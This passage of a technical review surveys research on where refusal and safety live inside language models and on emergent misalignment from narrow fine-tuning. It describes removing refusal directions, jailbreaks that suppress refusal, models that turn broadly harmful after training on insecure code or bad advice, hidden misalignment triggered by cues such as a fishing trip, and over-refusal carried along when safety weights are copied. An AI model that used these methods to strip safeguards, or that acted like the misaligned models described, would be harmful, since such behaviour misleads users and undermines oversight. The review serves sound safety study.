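which leaves nothing along $\hat r$. Chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Later work found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different positions in the text. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, can therefore suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. Removing refusal from a model may also leave its ability to recognize harm intact.

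*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety or content policy, and others concerned requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though those for safety and policy were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced the same trade-off, in which the model refused more of the requests it should refuse but also more harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, and each adds its own features that shape the style of the refusal. If that is right, the core features aren't specific to safety and would also be active when a model declines to book a flight because it has no way to do so.

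### Safety neurons

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector and multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

*SafeSeek* (2026) describes two ways to find the neurons involved in safety. One compares a safety-trained model with its base model and scores each neuron $n$ by how much its activation $a_n$ differs between them, averaged over harmful requests $x$:

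$$S(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\,\bigl|\,a_n^{\text{safe}}(x) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x)\,\bigr|$$

The other method looks within one model for neurons that activate on harmful requests but not on benign ones. A neuron that scores high on either method responds to something about harmful requests, but it could also help the model teach chemistry or write a crime novel.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found a small set of safety neurons that stayed consistent across trials. Copying these neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into an unaligned model made the unaligned model safer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) concludes from several later studies that models rely on less than 1% of their parameters to suppress harmful content.

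The small set of neurons involved in safety may not be separate from those involved in other behavior. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* also looked for neurons involved in helpfulness and found that they overlapped heavily with the safety neurons. The paper suggests that this overlap may explain the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training. The models it studied learned safety through a method that only rescales activations, and the paper notes that full fine-tuning might affect the neurons differently.

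### Copying safety from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) worked with weights instead of activations. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into its base model and counted how many refusals transferred.

They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In the first pair, built on the Qwen architecture, the base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the safety-trained model was RealSafe-R1-7B. The developers of RealSafe-R1-7B used about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks to train it. In the second pair, the base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the safety-trained model was made by further training the instruction-tuned variant of Llama-3.1-8B. They do not say whether this base model was itself instruction-tuned, so the weights copied in the second pair may carry some instruction tuning as well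 as safety training.

From each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. A hybrid that behaves like the base model should therefore refuse about 0 of the 30, and one that behaves like the safety-trained model should refuse about 30. The researchers inspected every answer by hand. The table shows the number of refusals.

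| Weights copied | Qwen: TwinPrompt | Qwen: SGXSTest | Qwen: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 only | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

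Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights in every comparison. On a new set of 100 harmful requests for the Qwen pair, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8. This is the study's most solid result, although the MLPs' size may explain part of it. MLPs hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as attention in these two architectures, so copying them transfers far more of what safety training changed.

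The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. The team divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search, starting from the base model and repeatedly adding the block that raised refusals most. The search picked layers 8–11 first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. But in the Llama pair, this block alone produced only two, zero and one refusals on the three benchmarks, and every block scored zero on SGXSTest, so the search broke the tie by counting other safe answers. On the larger set for the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block restored 11. Copying the whole second half of that network restored 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, even though layers 8–11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half did much better. Refusal seems to depend more on some layers than others, but not on a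 single block that an engineer could remove.

Copying the blocks together also had a different effect from the sum of copying each one separately. On TwinPrompt, the eight Llama blocks produced three refusals in total when the team copied them one at a time, and 21 when it copied them all together. On AdvBench, the seven Qwen blocks produced 47 refusals in total one at a time and 27 together. Safety training probably adjusted each block to the inputs it receives from the other adjusted blocks, so a block behaves differently when placed among blocks without safety training.

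Zong and colleagues emphasize that adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, six Qwen blocks produced 24 refusals and all seven produced 19. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, refusals fell from 8 to 4 when the search added the seventh block. Some of these drops could be chance, because the models sampled their answers randomly. The team also tested the hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, adding the blocks in three different orders. The order makes no difference to the weights once all seven Qwen blocks are in place, yet the three tests of this same hybrid counted 3, 3 and 6 mistaken refusals. A drop from 64 to 61 refusals on the larger set, which the study also counts as an example, is therefore weak evidence that adding a block reduced refusals. The gap between 3 and 21 in the Llama pair is much too large to attribute to chance.

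Copying the safety-trained MLPs transferred mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. The larger set included 100 harmless requests, chosen, like the 100 harmful ones, because the two original models disagreed on them. The hybrid with all the safety-trained MLPs refused 33 of the harmless requests, while the hybrids with all the attention weights or either half of the layers refused at most 7. Mistaken refusals rose steadily as the team added MLP blocks, from 1 with one block to 23 with six. In the Llama pair, the MLPs restored few mistaken refusals (none of 5 on TwinPrompt and 3 of 18 on SGXSTest). Whether a transplant carries over-refusal therefore appears to depend on the source model's training. An operator who copied the RealSafe MLPs as a safety module would also import much of that model's excessive caution.

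### Looking for a subspace that holds only safety

None of these experiments tested whether the weights that restore refusal are also used for something else, such as arithmetic. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

They started from the alignment update, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$, where $W_0$ is the pretrained-only base model and $W_A$ the version its developer trained to be helpful and safe. This is the task vector of alignment training. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition breaks the update into simple pieces and sorts them by size:

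$$\Delta_A = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The first pieces account for most of the change. If alignment training had stored safety in a few directions of its own, those directions should be among the first $u_i$.

Put the first $k$ of these directions side by side in a matrix $U_k$. The projection

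$$P_k = U_k U_k^\top$$

keeps the part of an update that lies within those $k$ directions, and $I - P_k$ keeps the rest. In three dimensions with $k = 2$, the two directions would span a floor. $P_k$ would turn an arrow into its shadow on the floor, and $I - P_k$ would keep only its height.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the aligned model on new data and split the resulting update, $\Delta_T$, into $P_k\Delta_T$ and $(I-P_k)\Delta_T$. They could then add only one part to the aligned model and test its effect. This matters in practice because several proposed defenses against harmful fine-tuning rely on such projections.

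In the first experiment, the researchers made two updates, one from 20,000 math problems and the other from 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They kept only the part of each update inside the top $k$ directions. As a control, they instead kept only the part inside randomly chosen directions. A language model rated the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and GSM8K, a school math test, measured usefulness.

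The top directions contained about the same share of the useful and harmful updates, measured by the sum of squared weight changes, and no more than random directions did. But for both updates, this share affected behavior more than an equal share in other directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, math training raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the directions gave 55%, compared with 53% for a random half. Harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.09. Keeping only the top half gave 1.92, compared with 1.78 for a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the top directions changes behavior strongly, and that these directions are not specific to safety.

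The results in their tables are less even than this conclusion implies. In Llama 2 7B, the top half of the directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, while a random half preserved 21%. For math, the figures were 60% and 50%. The directions matter for both, but more for harmfulness in this model. That would be consistent with safety being partly concentrated in these directions, though they are not exclusive to it.

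In the second experiment, the team imitated a common accident by training on math data mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the mixture. Qwen2.5-1.5B's math accuracy rose from 47% to 60%, and its harmfulness score rose from 1.55 to 2.16. The team then used $I - P_k$ to remove the part of the update inside the top directions. Removing all of an update restores the aligned model, so both scores had to fall eventually. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen first, but the two fell together. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

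Perhaps safety has a subspace, but the alignment update doesn't reveal it. The third experiment therefore compared the updates with each other. For each update, the researchers took the smallest set of directions that captured a chosen share of it. With these directions as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, numbering $k_V$ and $k_W$, the overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

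The numerator adds the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The result is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.1.

Harmful training undoes what alignment training did, so if both act on a special region for safety, their updates should overlap more with each other than with the math update. But their overlap was not the highest of the three pairs in any layer of any model. The harmful and math updates overlapped most. The team also made its own safety-tuned models by training the base models on safe answers. In these models, the overlap was highest between the math and safety updates, and much lower between the harmful and safety updates.

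In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts through the models and measured the overlap between the activation subspaces. In some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the math problems than with the other harmful set. Replacing the math problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals did not change the conclusion.

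The team also repeated the projections one layer at a time and tried a different method of safety training, but neither revealed a separate subspace. General knowledge scores and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed in the two models they checked, so a general decline in ability doesn't explain the results.

### Sufficient, necessary and exclusive

The two groups of findings look contradictory because "safety is located here" can mean three things. A part is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes a model refuse. It is necessary if removing it makes the model stop refusing. It is exclusive if it affects refusal and nothing else. A part can be necessary without being exclusive, just as a building's main switch is necessary for the lights but also controls the lifts.

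| Experiment | Property tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the refusal direction | Sufficient | Models refuse even harmless requests |
| Remove the refusal direction | Necessary | Models refuse far fewer harmful requests |
| Copy safety-trained MLPs into the base model | Sufficient | 61 of 100 refusals return in the Qwen pair |
| Compare safety neurons with helpfulness neurons | Exclusive | Heavy overlap |
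| Project later updates with $P_k$ or $I - P_k$ | Exclusive | Math and harmfulness rise and fall together |
| Compare the subspaces of different updates | Exclusive | Safety and harmful updates never overlap most |

The positive results concern whether part of a model is sufficient and necessary for safety behavior, and the negative ones concern whether that part serves only safety, so both can be correct. Ponkshe and colleagues make much the same point about steering. They accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but reject the stronger claim that safety has a stable subspace that can be edited without affecting anything else.

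The transplant study also provides some evidence about necessity, because a base model with safety-trained MLPs is nearly the same as a safety-trained model with its old attention weights put back. That hybrid kept 61 of 100 refusals, while the opposite hybrid, with the old MLPs and the new attention weights, kept only 8. Most refusals therefore needed the changes to the MLPs. But even all the MLP changes together were not enough for 39 of the 100, which also needed changes elsewhere, mainly in attention unless the few remaining weights matter a lot.

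Safety behavior can also depend on one part of a model and still weaken in later training when that part is left unchanged. Zong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and others, which used pruning to find safety-critical regions covering about 3% of a model's parameters. Removing those regions weakens safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues note in their review of this work that freezing them while the rest of the model trains isn't enough to preserve it. Training can apparently still weaken safety by changing the weights next to the frozen ones.

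The evidence against exclusivity has weaknesses. The alignment update includes everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including how to follow instructions, so we would expect its main directions to help with math. The safety-tuned models were supposed to avoid this problem, but their training had little effect. In Llama 2 7B, it lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's own aligned version scored 1.74. A subspace taken from a model that is still mostly unsafe may capture little of what makes a model safe. The harmful and math updates may also overlap so much because both began from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. That would not explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the math and safety updates overlapped most.

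The overlap measure can also miss a difference that a simple classifier would find. If every harmful prompt produced an activation of $+u$ and every harmless one $-u$, the sign would separate them perfectly, but their overlap would be 1 because both sets lie on the same line. More realistically, two sets of activations could share 99 of 100 dimensions and differ in the one that controls refusal. The fourth experiment therefore doesn't rule out a refusal direction. It shows that harmful and harmless prompts use mostly the same space, as expected of a network that has to process both.

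Linearity is another limit, as Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge. Using a projection means assuming that a direction has the same function at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward a task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. If a direction's function can depend on its strength, safety might be separate in a way that no linear subspace captures, which would make it harder to find and remove.

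The transplant and projection experiments also used models with at most 8 billion weights, and they mostly measured safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusal is a comparatively simple act with recognizable wording. Giving more weight to an ageing parent's welfare, by contrast, has to change the content of answers in many different situations, so locating refusal in the weights would be weak evidence that values such as tradition or benevolence have a location too.

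### What single-purpose neurons would mean for values

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neural networks have more orderly parts than their field had assumed. Many in the field had believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained separate models to extract cleaner features from groups of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as compactly in terms of neurons as in terms of those features.

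In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one role and how far the analysis extends into weak activations, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found in a different model that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some mix unrelated meanings.

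Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can have different uses in different contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

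Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that a value has neurons of its own. A model that refuses to explain how to poison someone might have one neuron that responds to toxic substances, another that responds to requests for instructions, a third that responds to an intention to hurt somebody, and a fourth that makes an apology more likely. Each would have one clear function, but the first would also be active in a pharmacology lesson, the second in a request for a recipe, and the fourth in a letter about a late delivery. The refusal would come from their combination, and removing any of them would affect other answers.

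Each neuron can therefore have one job without each value having its own neuron. The idea that each neuron has one job is compatible with the overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons, and with the finding that any update has strong effects along the same directions. In Shone and Dunlap's results on facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Values may well be similarly spread out yet readable, although nobody has shown this for Schwartz's values.

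The number of neurons involved also limits how far anyone could read a value by hand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These figures cover everything the model does on a token, not just one value, and they don't test whether each neuron has one job. They suggest that cataloguing a large model's neurons would need automated help. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and another model could use a description to distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy.

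Readable neurons would be most useful for inspecting a value module before anyone uses it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had from pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor discover behavior that the training had hidden. They also steered models with the output vectors of individual neurons about as well as trained methods did. If an adapter for tradition works the same way, it mostly strengthens and weakens existing neurons. An engineer who looked at the neurons it changes most might find some for custom and family and others for formal wording or refusal. The engineer would then know which side effects to test for, but could not simply delete the unwanted changes, because the traditional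 advice may depend on some of the same neurons.

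## Why narrow training can change values broadly

An adapter that strengthens and weakens existing neurons can affect everything those neurons contribute to. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an extreme example in *Emergent misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Researchers now use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

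A control experiment suggested that the code itself did not cause the broad misalignment. The team trained another model on nearly identical code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Most of the misalignment disappeared.

To measure the effect, the team had a judge model score the tested model's answers to open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had chosen the eight for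 showing interesting behavior, so 6% is the fairer figure.

This matters for value modules because developers also train them on narrow sets of examples. An adapter from this experiment could be labelled "writes insecure code", and tests on code would support that label but miss the broader misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, personal finance and career development. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while matching datasets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, so a developer who skims the training data for a career-advice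 module could easily miss the harmful examples.

Emergent misalignment shows up mainly as harmful answers to harmless questions, and is different from the loss of refusals that can follow fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw no strong change on a standard jailbreak test in models that had become misaligned in this way.

### A character that already exists in the model

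One explanation is that a model treats its training data as evidence about the speaker, because continuing text well requires representing what kind of person is writing. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious in other matters too, so a model that revises its picture of the speaker will change its answers on every topic. When the user asks for insecure code to teach with, the model can attribute the code to the request and has no reason to revise that picture. The rival explanation is that the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behavior as well.

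Wang and colleagues found support for the speaker explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations into simpler features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each one. The feature they named "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. But the team found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning used an existing character or created the pattern.

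Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore looked for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt and then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four domains, including code and extreme sports, and for each obtained a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

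The four subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.513 out of 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.801), which is unsurprising because formal prose looks much the same in medicine and programming. But the shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, so most of what the four subspaces had in common was not style.

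Nadaf then trained an adapter on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations at three layers, on every pass through the model. None of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the projection and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size instead. Conversely, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model while it answered questions. As the amount added increased, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

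The subspace was therefore necessary for misalignment to form and sufficient to produce it. But removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, either because the model could express the trait in other ways or because removal was a weaker intervention at that stage.

### Why the bad part was hard to cut out

An operator can always delete a harmful adapter, but it is harder to keep the adapter and remove only the broad misalignment. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training to do this, and all of them failed.

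One edit tried to remove the model's general disposition without removing its ability to portray a bad character on request, but it reduced the ability at least as much as the disposition. Another edit subtracted the persona component from the adapter's weight change. This did not reduce misalignment, and the component made up only 0.3% of the change. In the last attempt, Nadaf stopped the weights from writing into the persona subspace. The edited model became misaligned again at the same dose of the persona vector as before, and about 97% of the newly extracted persona directions lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

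All three edits translated the activation subspace into weights in the same way, and the weights they changed were mostly unrelated to those fine-tuning had used. A better-targeted edit might therefore still work. The method also failed during training when Nadaf applied the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations. In that run, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that a direction can control a behavior without corresponding to a separate region of the weights.

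The successful method had a major drawback, because removing the subspace during training also lowered the score for the narrow behavior, reckless advice in the trained domain, from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of this drop comes from the measurement itself, because Nadaf derived the score from the same alignment ratings as the main result. But a real drop would also make sense, since being a reckless adviser on one topic is part of being a reckless character. Nadaf could not tell whether the projection had removed misalignment or the model's capacity to represent any bad character.

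Other results in the study weaken the speaker explanation. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, when insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did. An ordinary chat dataset pushed it further than either. The experiments all used one model with 14 billion weights. Because that model was already instruction-tuned, they can't show whether the persona subspace came from pretraining or later training.

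### Why training prefers the general lesson

Even if a reckless character is available in the model, training could still teach only the narrow behavior. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn the general behavior instead because it is a more efficient and more stable solution. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps fitting after a small disturbance. To give reckless advice only about money, a model has to learn both recklessness and a condition that switches it on. A model that is reckless on every topic doesn't need that condition, and training doesn't penalize the broader recklessness because the data contain only questions about money.

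Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step). They looked for a run that had learned the financial data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The few apparent cases shrank as they tested on more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. The schedule search supports Soligo and colleagues, but it covered only one model and one dataset, and some other kind of training might still find the narrow solution.

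Reinforcement learning provides further support. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy complete answers, which could carry many traces of a malicious author. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model using only a numerical reward for each inaccurate answer, and it still became broadly misaligned. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

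A preference for general solutions also makes value modules possible. Nobody can write training examples for every question a church member might ask, so a tradition module has to generalize from a few thousand examples to the rest. Wu and colleagues relied on the same kind of generalization when they taught models beliefs through everyday reactions. The developer wants the value to spread to new questions without the carelessness, deference or dishonesty in the examples, but training has no built-in way to separate them.

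### Whether different fine-tunes share a mechanism

If every harmful fine-tune relied on the same mechanism, a developer could look for it in any new module and perhaps disable it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads that play the same role in different harmful fine-tunes. They trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each adapter, they computed a misalignment direction, then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model to see which heads moved the activations along that direction.

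Three of the 368 heads appeared in the top five for all three adapters. Then, while the fine-tuned models generated answers, the researchers replaced the top five heads' outputs with what the base model would have produced.

| Adapter trained on | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
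| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so which heads were chosen within those layers mattered. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transplanting their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which answers the model preferred. The test used only nine prompts and one training run per adapter, and a substantial share of misaligned answers remained. The search also left out the MLPs, which accounted for most of the refusals in Zong and colleagues' transplant experiments.

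Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a universal mechanism. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from the training data drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best layer, so the correlation is weaker for individual prompts. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, distance had no consistent effect. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a general evil persona.

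That conclusion holds against a complete switch of persona, but a persona that is more active in some contexts than others would produce the same pattern. The team's results on directions are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical training and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

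The difference may come from the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Haseeb and Tahir used three datasets that all consist of requests for advice. Nadaf also used three datasets of advice requests for another result, in which separately trained adapters changed the activations in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90). These fine-tunes may look alike partly because their training data share a format, so a developer could not assume that a direction taken from one misaligned module would repair another.

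### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein made the broadest attempt to reproduce the original experiment. They trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

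Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights, and across all 13 models the effect grew with size (correlation 0.67). But smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on other datasets. After training on bad advice, Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of a larger set of 168 prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and others in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. Developers of value modules will mostly train on advice, so the low rates for insecure code are weak evidence that their modules will be safe.

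Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tends to appear late in training. They saved each model every five steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that version had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. Stopping early takes little extra compute and needs no access to the model's activations. It worked less often for medical training, where it avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. The researchers note that misalignment is harder to separate from the task when the two are close in meaning. Advice about duty and independence is much closer to a model's general values than Python code is.

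The length of the training answers can also distort the results. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. The original misalignment was real, but the model's apparent resistance to retraining came from the difference in length.

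A single rate of misalignment also hides what kind of change took place. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If $r_b$ is the rate of behavior $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

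which expresses the increase as a share of the room there was for it. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, as does a rise from 0% to 50%. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data.

Scores on Betley's eight questions tracked the overall size of the shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions, averaged over the models, but raised discrimination by 0.18. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size, although the largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the 200 billion in Schreiber and Goldstein's result. Each combination had only one training run, and the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points of general capability,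 which may account for some of its shift. An operator who checks a new module with one general score could miss that it makes the model more deceptive or biased.

### Traits that remain behind a trigger

Mixing good examples with bad ones, or training on good examples afterwards, can suppress misalignment but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment completely in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a model may still be misaligned even when it appears aligned.

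In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. Its answers were also harmless when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove this reaction to coding cues.

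Even in the educational control, where GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes, the model learned the trait but tied it to the context of those requests. It looked aligned until the test questions included wording from them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also found that adding clean examples sometimes strengthened a hidden effect of poisoned ones.

A module for the network of churches could have the same defect. If a small share of its training examples gave manipulative advice about inheritance, it might pass every general test and behave badly only when a member asked about a will. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing and later training still reduced misalignment overall, including when the trigger was present, so these measures are worth using. But testers also need to include questions that resemble the training data.

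### Keeping a trait out with an inoculation adapter

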